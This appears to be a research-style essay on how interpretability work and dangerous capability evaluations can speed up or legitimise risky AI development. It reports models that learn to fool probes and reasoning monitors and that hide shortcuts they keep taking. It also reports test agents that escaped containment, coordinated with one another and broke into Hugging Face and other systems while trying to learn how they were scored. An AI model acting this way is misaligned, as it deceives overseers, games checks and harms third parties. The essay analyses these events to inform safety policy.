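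A head in an early layer attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so "Curie" is marked as following "Marie". When "Marie" comes up again, the induction head in a later layer finds the word with that mark, "Curie", and copies it. The researchers argued that this mechanism explains much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

Later that year, another group used the finding in work on reducing the computation needed to process long texts. A transformer compares each word with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. State space models avoid this by carrying forward a running summary of the text. The computation they need grows only a little faster than the text's length, but they were worse at language. To find out why, the group tested them on small artificial tasks such as associative recall, where a model is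 given pairs like "a 2, b 5, c 1", then "b", and must answer "5". According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post, the group's paper sketched how a two-layer attention model could do this, and took the idea from the work on induction heads.

State space models turned out to be bad at recalling a particular earlier word and comparing it with the current one. The group's new design, H3 (short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos"), added a component for each task. H3 came close to a transformer of similar size at predicting ordinary text, and a version that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the transformer. The Hyena paper, which presents a design that builds on H3, also credits the research on induction heads.

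The post's writer thought neither design would shorten timelines much or become the state of the art, but took the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously because of the two designs. Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher, replied that other designers had credited such work before. As far as Chan knew, none of the resulting gains had reached the best models or persisted in larger ones.

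Mamba, a state space design from late 2023, reuses part of H3, and companies such as Nvidia and AI21 Labs have released models that mix Mamba layers with attention. The companies with the strongest models keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't tell whether this work has improved them. Even if it has, the induction heads paper deserves only part of the credit, because associative recall tasks are older than that paper and H3's designers might have found the weakness without it.

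### What counts as an interpretability success

Potts says the list of improvements from interpretability research could be very long, and he names H3 and a later design, BASED. His list goes back to 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of tracing an image classifier's decisions to find a classifier that beat the state of the art. He wants the field to produce more concrete improvements to models and to depend less on AI safety, whereas someone who fears faster AI progress would want the opposite.

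Chan doubts that such gains last, citing the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs that rely on human insight. Potts replies that interpretability doesn't have to lead to hand-crafted designs. His example is positional encodings, which tell a transformer the order of the words. Researchers studied why early versions worked badly on long texts and found better ones, which helped make today's long prompts possible. Positional encodings also come up in the discussion with Chan as one of the few exceptions to the Bitter Lesson.

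Potts and Chan therefore disagree less about the history than about what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal study of how networks behave, and by that definition the field has clearly helped to build the leading models. But engineers who want better models do this kind of study whether or not they care about safety. The record under a narrower definition is more relevant to a funder deciding whether to pay for more safety-motivated interpretability, and it shows only modest known contributions to capabilities.

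### Choosing training data

Some newer gains come from sparse autoencoders, which safety researchers also use to audit models. In *From Insight to Action*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) used them to select training examples for mathematics, summarisation and translation. For mathematics, they first looked for features active on a large share (such as 80%) of a set of school-level problems. They then amplified these features one at a time and kept the one that most improved the model's answers. They ranked about 93,700 training examples by how strongly each activated that feature, and trained the model on the top half.

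Their most striking result is for Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, which solved 37.8% of 500 test problems, compared with 32.2% when trained on all the examples. The gain is 5.6 percentage points, or 17.4% in relative terms. A problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right.

| Model | Before training | Random half of the data | All the data | Selected half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2% | 29.2% | 32.2% | 37.8% |
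| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6% | 40.8% | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.7% | 58.7% | 60.8% | 61.1% |

For the two larger models, the selected half beat the full dataset by only about four and one or two problems in 500, respectively. It still beat a random half by 5 and 2.4 points, so the method looks more useful for saving data than for raising the best achievable score. The method is also sensitive to its settings. When Shi and colleagues scored the examples with five features instead of one, Gemma's result fell to 31.8%, slightly worse than with all the data.

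They think the gains depend on the quality of the autoencoders. For Gemma they had a high-quality public set from Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, while for Qwen they had the resources to train autoencoders for only some of the layers. If they are right, better tools for safety research would also bring larger capability gains. But Gemma was also the smallest and weakest of the three models, and the study can't separate the effect of autoencoder quality from that of the model's size and ability.

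*IRDS* (2026) describes a similar method for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The method selects problems that a model still fails but can learn from, and uses a sparse autoencoder to spread them across different types. Across six tests, it beat its strongest competitor by 3.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two Qwen models, but by only 0.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. It used about a tenth as much compute as one alternative. People can also inspect which types of problem it chose, so it makes training easier to check as well as more efficient.

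All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the savings apply only to the last stages of training. The results show that interpretability can now measurably improve models, but not that it brings powerful AI noticeably closer.

### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire wants to control what a model learns from each training example. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, calls this "intentional design" in his February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* and compares the advance to the step from selective breeding to genetic engineering.

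In McGrath's example, a model trains on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang, so it gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can break down each training update by feature and see which parts strengthen pirate speech. Blocking those parts fails, because the examples still reward pirate speech and training produces another representation of it. McGrath says that other algorithms can select what the model learns without this problem. He calls the principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the calculation that determines how training changes each weight.

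Such control could prevent a model from picking up bad habits along with useful skills. McGrath also expects it to let models learn from far fewer examples, since an expert could explain in words what was wrong with an answer instead of only scoring it. He predicts a dramatically better return on computing power. If he is right, the spillover would be much larger than any from H3.

Goodfire's first demonstration is more limited. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning requires a quick way to score each answer, but checking facts usually takes a person or a large model with web search. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims by Gemma-3-12B, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the verdicts. One probe locates factual claims and another estimates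 whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma can keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and those scores are used to train Gemma.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 new prompts, without making Gemma worse on standard benchmarks. Goodfire's summary, also called *Features as Rewards*, breaks this figure down. Only about 10 percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. Correcting false claims contributed 12.5 points, and another 35 came from Gemma no longer building on those mistakes in the rest of its answer. The original model gained 24.9 points from this last effect without any extra training. Most of the improvement therefore depends on running the probes and inserting corrections while the model is in use.

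The low cost may matter more for capabilities than the 58%. The training took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini as the judge. Reinforcement learning has worked best in areas such as mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers cheaply. Goodfire expects probes to work for other tasks that are expensive to judge. If they do, companies could use reinforcement learning to improve many more skills.

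McGrath writes that Goodfire's aims are scientific discovery and better alignment, and that it isn't trying to build superintelligence through self-improving AI. The company also sells intentional design as a product. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* offers customers Silico, a platform for training and debugging their models.

Critics fear that Goodfire will help the leading AI companies use these methods. In the discussion of his post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Neel Nanda doubted that this was the plan, because a leading company could reproduce the work for less than Goodfire would want to charge. But the ideas would spread even if Goodfire never sold to these companies. OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire, so a leading company might also acquire the people who developed the ideas.

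### When training spoils the signal

Using interpretability in training has a second drawback, which applies even if it doesn't make models more capable. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a lie detector responds to its activations. The model can avoid the penalty by lying less, or by lying in ways the detector misses. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

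Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". He argues, in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), that developers should train only on a model's final output and reserve interpretability for detecting misbehavior. Written reasoning has a similar problem. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that models can learn to fool a monitor that reads their reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a penalty for shortcuts that led a model to discuss them less but take more of them without mentioning it.

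The damage can be hard to notice. In the earlier example, a model had a 20% chance of having a dangerous aim, and an audit that caught half of such aims reduced the chance of a dangerous release to 10%. Suppose that training against a probe halves the chance of a dangerous aim to 10%, but also weakens the audit so that it catches only one in ten. The chance of a dangerous release is then 9%, a slight improvement. But a company that assumed the audit still caught half would estimate the chance at 5%, and might drop other safeguards.

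Goodfire argues that this depends on how developers use the probe. In its hallucination work, the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the text that the model in training had written. The model in training could therefore improve its score only by changing its text, not by changing its own activations. Goodfire reports that the probes worked equally well on the trained model afterwards and could still pick out the best of 32 attempted corrections.

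McGrath also suggests training with one set of interpretability methods and testing with another. Sparse autoencoders require little enough computation to use throughout training, while a final audit could use slower methods, such as activation oracles and AI investigators. He concedes that different methods may rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information, so a model that evades one might evade others. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, also considers some training techniques too likely to cause problems, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

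A frozen copy prevents only the most direct kind of evasion. Byrnes acknowledges, in discussing a related design, that if a system happens to find a deception the probe misses, the reward will reinforce it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of research on this problem, describes models that learned to present cheating as good engineering, which lowered the probe's score. The review still considers Goodfire's experiment acceptable, partly because a model can easily earn the reward honestly, by stating what it knows and otherwise admitting ignorance. Honesty might be much less rewarding for a model with a dangerous aim.

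Hallucinations are also an unusually favourable test because researchers can check the probes against outside facts. They have no independent record of a model's real aims, so they might not find out if a probe for hidden aims became less accurate during training.

Nanda thinks these uncertainties are a reason to do the research. He argues that developers always train on an imperfect measure of what they want, and he sees no basic reason to allow measures based on behaviour but forbid those based on activations. Some goals may be easier to specify using activations, such as that a model shouldn't behave well only because it knows it is in training. He is more worried about developers repeatedly retraining the probe during training, since the model might come to represent its thoughts in ways that no probe can detect.

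Critics replied that auditors need at least one detector that played no part in training. If developers train only on behaviour, auditors can still check the written reasoning and then the activations, but they may have nothing left to check if developers train on the activations too. One critic also expected companies to use any method that seemed to work until somebody proved that it hid problems. Nanda answered that activations allow many kinds of detector, and that one may still work when another fails.

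Nanda also expected leading companies to avoid using activations in training for now, because it would complicate their systems. But another commenter estimated that adding probes would take a few days at most. The added complexity is therefore a weak safeguard, and companies could start before anyone knows which detectors survive training.

Whether the benefits of intentional design outweigh its harms depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, intentional design is mainly a way to build better products, and it matters little if training makes a detector unreliable. If alignment is moderately hard, both the possible benefit and the possible damage are large, because training might remove a bad aim that audits could otherwise have found. If alignment is very hard, a model may evade the detectors anyway, and the clearest effect of intentional design might be to make the model more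 capable.

### Whether to publish

Worry about H3 also helped start a dispute over whether researchers should publish interpretability findings at all. In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan suggested that the more useful a finding is for safety, the more it may also advance capabilities, because understanding how a model works helps people improve it as well as control it. They recommended publishing widely only what has little potential to advance capabilities.

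In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares proposed a closed network across organisations, whose members would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to findings that would significantly improve models, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected researchers to find serious capability improvements before they learned enough to prevent a catastrophe, and thought they would need to stop publishing before then. He considered it much more important to keep ordinary capabilities research private.

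The commenter 1a3orn replied that Soares was treating interpretability as a search for a few great insights. 1a3orn argued that it also consists of software tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in return for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

The value of that trade depends on how soon powerful AI would otherwise arrive. If it would be five years away, losing six months leaves four and a half years for safety work, and the tools would make up for the loss if they made all of that work about 11% more productive. With ten years left, a gain of about 5% would be enough, but with one year left, safety researchers would have to become twice as productive.

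Other participants disagreed about the field as a whole. One thought it was probably harmful overall, because any finding can be used for either alignment or capabilities, and alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it. Someone else pointed out that the difficulty of alignment could also be a reason to publish. If researchers already have many ways to improve models, one more may add little, while a single workable approach to alignment could help enormously. Another commenter thought that interpretability was still far from dangerous and that obstacles to sharing research would keep it from thriving as an academic field.

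Publication is probably right for most interpretability work, because the measured capability gains have been small so far. Sharing findings only within a closed network would also fail to prevent some of the most important spillover. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train some of the most capable models, have large interpretability teams, and a finding kept out of journals can still reach capabilities researchers at the same company. Secrecy would mainly keep the finding from competitors, academics and outside auditors, which would add to the company's lead and make its safety claims harder to check. It makes more sense for the occasional result that its discoverers expect to make models much more capable, provided they can also keep it from their own company's capabilities teams.

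Researchers can also reduce spillover by choosing narrower questions. The participant who thought the field harmful recommended studying how models represent values instead of how transformers work in general, because findings about values would mostly help alignment. Someone replied that broad research is more likely to reveal problems nobody knew to look for.

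## How dangerous capability evaluations can advertise and spread capabilities

Evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities face much the same publication problem as interpretability researchers. To warn people that a model can do something harmful, they have to get the model to do it and then report the result. Regulators can learn from that work, but so can rivals, investors and attackers.

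### How an evaluation runs

Evaluators start from a threat model, a description of how an AI system could contribute to severe harm. The system might, for example, help criminals break into computers, or copy itself onto machines that its developer doesn't control. The evaluators then write tasks that require the abilities this would take, such as finding a flaw in a program, and decide what counts as success.

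The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A language model only produces text, so evaluators connect it to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and see the results. They also improve its instructions, correct avoidable errors and sometimes give it extra training. If they stop too early, they may mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR produces the best-known score in the field. Staff choose a scaffold and fix problems on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each of more than a hundred other tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and check the runs for cheating. The work takes at least one or two weeks.

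The score is called a time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do the same tasks and records how long they take. It then models the AI's chance of success as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a task takes a person and b determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure is approximate, and it describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. METR (2026) notes that other conventions for the human times could change it by a factor of more than 1.25, and that results above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's present tasks.

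*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommends that developers use the results of dangerous capability evaluations to decide whether to train or release a model and how strongly to protect it. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and at first limited the model's strongest abilities in that area to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

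### Tasks and methods that others can reuse

A task with an automatic scorer also provides most of what a developer needs for reinforcement learning. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* therefore warns that others could train models on sets of dangerous tasks. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which also helps keep scores reliable, because a model trained on the tasks could score well without being equally capable on other tasks.

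There is little direct evidence of such training, because companies rarely disclose what they train on. It would have been easy in 2025, when the leading models' time horizons depended heavily on 14 tasks with public topics, each lasting one to four hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes related evidence from an OpenAI training run. When their normal tools failed, agents increasingly learned to exploit flaws in their surroundings, and some earned rewards for it. The agents' tasks were not published evaluation tasks, but the case shows that a scored task can teach unintended skills.

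Elicitation methods spread more easily than tasks because a good one may fit in a sentence. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when it reasoned step by step. An evaluator who publishes a trick like that improves every similar model at once. But Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, notes that several people found this trick independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it even earlier. If a safety group had published it, the trick would have spread only slightly sooner.

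Evaluators also use methods from companies. METR's scaffolds include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The companies probably learn little from seeing METR use their own products. A criminal with an openly available model and no expert staff could learn more, so *Model evaluation for extreme risks* advises particular caution with methods that took creativity or specialist knowledge to develop. The paper also describes inventing a new way to deliberately make a model dangerous as much riskier than applying a standard one, and compares such invention to experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

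Evaluators have limited what they publish. When METR, then called ARC Evals, described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it left out the transcripts and the details of its agents. METR (2026) now restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename, and releases a model's time horizon only once the model is public. It eventually publishes much of its work on methods and tasks, so this policy does more to avoid alerting rivals than to stop people from reusing its methods.

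### Scores that attract money

METR's chart of time horizons has become famous well beyond AI safety. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes companies competing to beat one another's scores and Wall Street investors searching the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or ending. The article also links the chart to hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres and chips.

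This evidence is anecdotal and rests on a reporter's impression. The article names no investor who paid more because of the chart and no company that changed its training to score better. Internal plans that set a target time horizon, or sales contracts that depended on one, would be much stronger evidence.

Warnings can also attract investment. OpenAI announced Astra's "critical" result while it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. An investor would infer that a model that is dangerously good at hacking is probably also good at programming. The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI intended the warning as advertising, and the company had safety reasons to give it.

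The size of the effect matters more than whether it exists. Suppose publicity for the chart raised investment in AI by 2–5%. By Christiano's estimate in the dispute over ChatGPT, that might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. A safety field that does 1,000 researcher-years of work a year would then lose about 19 to 38 researcher-years. METR has about 30 staff, so a year of their work would roughly make up for the loss if it were as valuable as average safety research. If the effect on timelines were ten times as large, their work would have to be about ten times as valuable to make up for it.

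### What rivals do when they know one another's capabilities

A published score might also make competitors less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this danger as a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

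Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others choose. Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected value is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. Reducing the lead to 0.03 raises the risk to 94%.

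The paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. With an internal evaluation, a team learns its own capability, which raises the risk. Publishing the results raises the risk further in the second and fourth rows but lowers it in the third. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, so a dangerous winner is unlikely unless every team is weak. But when capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind.

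This result depends on assuming that the team with the highest score always wins, that teams choose their safety level once, and that they cannot make agreements. Information in the model is also useful only for competing, which excludes the main reason to run an evaluation: to discover that precautions are inadequate. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make it harder for rivals to build trust.

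Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model of two states, a state ahead by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 98% chance if m is 20. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except in very decisive races. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply when they learn they are close. They also mention an earlier model in which a wide gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

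Secrecy can also intensify a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American atomic bomb project, which prioritized speed partly because nobody knew how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason to reveal capabilities. In its model, two companies can change speed at any time, while safety work advances at a fixed, slower rate. If AI gets ahead of safety work, a disaster could end both companies' profits. When that risk is high enough, both have reason to slow down, but hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. For example, if safety work advances at half the companies' top speed, a company that secretly races for six months while its rival keeps pace with safety work gains a lead equal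 to three months of progress at full speed. Capability tests by outsiders could expose the lead before it grew that large.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants race by repeatedly choosing between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 1.5 times as long and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback. Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, although the statistical support for this varied between analyses. Because a setback affected only the player who took the risk, the experiment provides little evidence about disasters that would affect everyone.

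It does suggest that companies may respond to a rival's conduct as well as its capabilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposes that developers tell one another promptly about alignment problems but reveal little about dangerous capabilities. They would report only that a model had passed some high danger threshold, and withhold the details until its release.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

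An evaluation can also do harm while it is running. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. To measure their maximum ability, it made the models less likely to refuse and left off safeguards that it uses in its products (OpenAI, 2026). The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The Record reports that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents also got into accounts at other companies and into OpenAI's own systems.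 OpenAI had missed warning signs weeks earlier. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Thorough elicitation makes this kind of harm more likely. Evaluators may underestimate a model's capabilities if they leave its safeguards on, but removing them means depending on containment, and the models that most need testing are also the best at escaping. In a fast takeoff, evaluators might have to test much more capable models before they had learned to contain the previous ones.

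The incident doesn't show that such tests do more harm than good. A model with these abilities might also have caused trouble in OpenAI's ordinary work, perhaps with fewer people watching. The break-in also drew attention. OpenAI delayed Astra, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the recent breaches led some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). But Hugging Face bore some of the harm from the break-in, and it had not agreed to take part in the test.

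### The cryptography announcement

Supporters of evaluations hope that a contained demonstration can prompt action before anyone gets hurt. In one possible example, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries.

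Even an announcement without technical details reveals that a capability is possible. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* repeats a saying that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Codebreakers elsewhere now know that AI can find cryptographic flaws, so they have more reason to search for them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, which makes a search look even more worthwhile.

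The announcement also sped up defenders. The two companies moved up their own switch to newer, unaffected standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, and the US government urged others to hurry. The announcement reduces the danger if it saves defenders more time than it saves attackers. Suppose it cuts the time defenders need from 36 months to 12, and the time attackers need from 24 months to 9. Attackers could then exploit the weakness for 3 months instead of 12. But a hospital that only speeds up from 36 months to 30 would be exposed for 21 months instead of 12. The benefit therefore depends on helping slow organisations move faster, and it is too early to know whether that will happen.

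Withholding details also has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed warnings that left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat. Bitcoin's price plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared, although almost nobody knew what the security weaknesses were.

Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already choosing new algorithms and could drop the weak ones. Full publication makes sense in such cases because it helps people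 avoid a flawed design before they depend on it.

### Who learns something new

Defenders of publication often reply that developers already know what their models can do. This is largely true of a company's own models, which it can test as much as it likes. It is less true of rivals' models, and the reply doesn't apply to investors or attackers. If developers do already know the results, publication also has less benefit, because most of the good must come from informing governments, the public and other outsiders.

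Christiano accepted this in 2023 and still favoured publishing. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the resulting acceleration. He expected outsiders to learn the most, since the people pushing AI forward already had a good sense of what models could do and were running into shortages of chips and trained staff. He also thought that extra investment now would reduce the overhang and return perhaps half of the lost time later, when a day might be worth two now, in which case the gain would cancel the loss.

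Christiano also thought that AI agents built from language models were unusually safe, and that they might become as useful as people before they showed any serious tendency to cheat on their goals. OpenAI's agents have since attacked another company to learn how a test was scored. This weakens his case for being relaxed about faster progress on agents, but his estimate of the benefits of sharing did not rely on that argument.

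The balance also depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it is decades away, investors drawn by the publicity have time to fund chip factories and train engineers, but governments also have time to act on the warnings. If it is a year or two away, extra money can achieve less, and the most important effect of a clear result could be to persuade leaders to slow down or strengthen their security. Publication is riskiest when the leading companies are so close that a few weeks could decide the race. If alignment is easy, rivals who cut corners on safety do less damage, and warnings about misuse are still useful.

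To be useful, a warning also has to change what somebody does. If legislators already accept that AI can help hackers, developing a more impressive attack to convince them would add risk for little benefit. If they do need convincing, evaluators can report that a model crossed a threshold and keep the tasks and methods private. Outsiders would then have to trust that the test was good, so an independent evaluator with access to the full results would need to check it.

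## How evaluations can legitimize risky development

A dangerous capability evaluation can do harm even if nobody misuses its tasks or results. When a model passes, its developer has a reason to release it. If the evaluation was weak, a cautious developer may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

### How a test result becomes a permission

Many AI companies have safety policies built on if-then commitments. The company promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches a set threshold, and goes ahead without them if tests suggest that the model is below it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that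 have adopted similar frameworks, which also helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions evaluators make when they infer that a model is safe to release because it fails proxy tasks, which stand in for harmful ones. But the tasks may not cover every threat, the model may be able to do harm without being able to do the proxy task, or the evaluators may not have brought out its full ability.

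Poor elicitation can make a model look much less capable than it is. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 5% on exploiting a common type of software flaw. With a better scaffold, the same model scored 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

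If each of the three assumptions has an independent 80% chance of holding, and the test catches a dangerous model only when all three hold, the test catches about 51% of dangerous models. A model that evaluators gave a 30% chance of being dangerous before the test still has about a 17% chance after passing. By the rule for interpretability audits, this test lowers risk only if the company was more than 49% likely to release the model without it.

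### Company reports in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the leading companies often failed to explain in their reports how their test results supported their conclusions. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have crossed its high-risk threshold. Its model o3 scored close to the top of the scale on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 below the threshold, or what results would have put it above. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison.

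Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what its cut-off scores meant or which tests it based that conclusion on. It had previously said that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored too high on one biology test for that test to rule out danger. It used the same test for Claude 4 without repeating the warning.

OpenAI argued that its models did not succeed often enough in professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to support its conclusion, but it did not say what score would have changed that conclusion.

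Some reports probably also understated what the models could do. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of a set of AI research tasks. METR had obtained 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after it allowed the model several attempts. Readers could not tell from the reports that the models were safe, although these results do not show that they were dangerous.

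Anthropic's reports had improved by 2026, though not on every point. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, places the model above the threshold for helping to make known weapons and below the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It reports "some uncertainty" about the second judgement and includes outside testing by METR.

The November system card for Mythos 5.2 describes reports that expert teams produced with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is below the higher biology threshold, but asks what score would have crossed it.

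In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It now makes an overall argument about each model, because tests set in advance may miss new dangers or turn out to be too strict. The change is reasonable, but it makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the company has lowered its standards.

An overall safety argument can also be weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

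### What happened when models approached a threshold

Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models now pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models tend to be available by the time such studies finish.

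Anthropic responded to this uncertainty cautiously, activating its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in May 2025. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. But a safeguard can fail without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk after finding it.

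Anthropic has also repeatedly changed its thresholds and the safeguards they require:

| Date | Subject | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models that can copy themselves and survive on their own | Reaching the threshold prompts more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security | No longer has to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a state |
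| February 2026 | Automated AI research | Drops the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher and keeps one for a dramatic acceleration |
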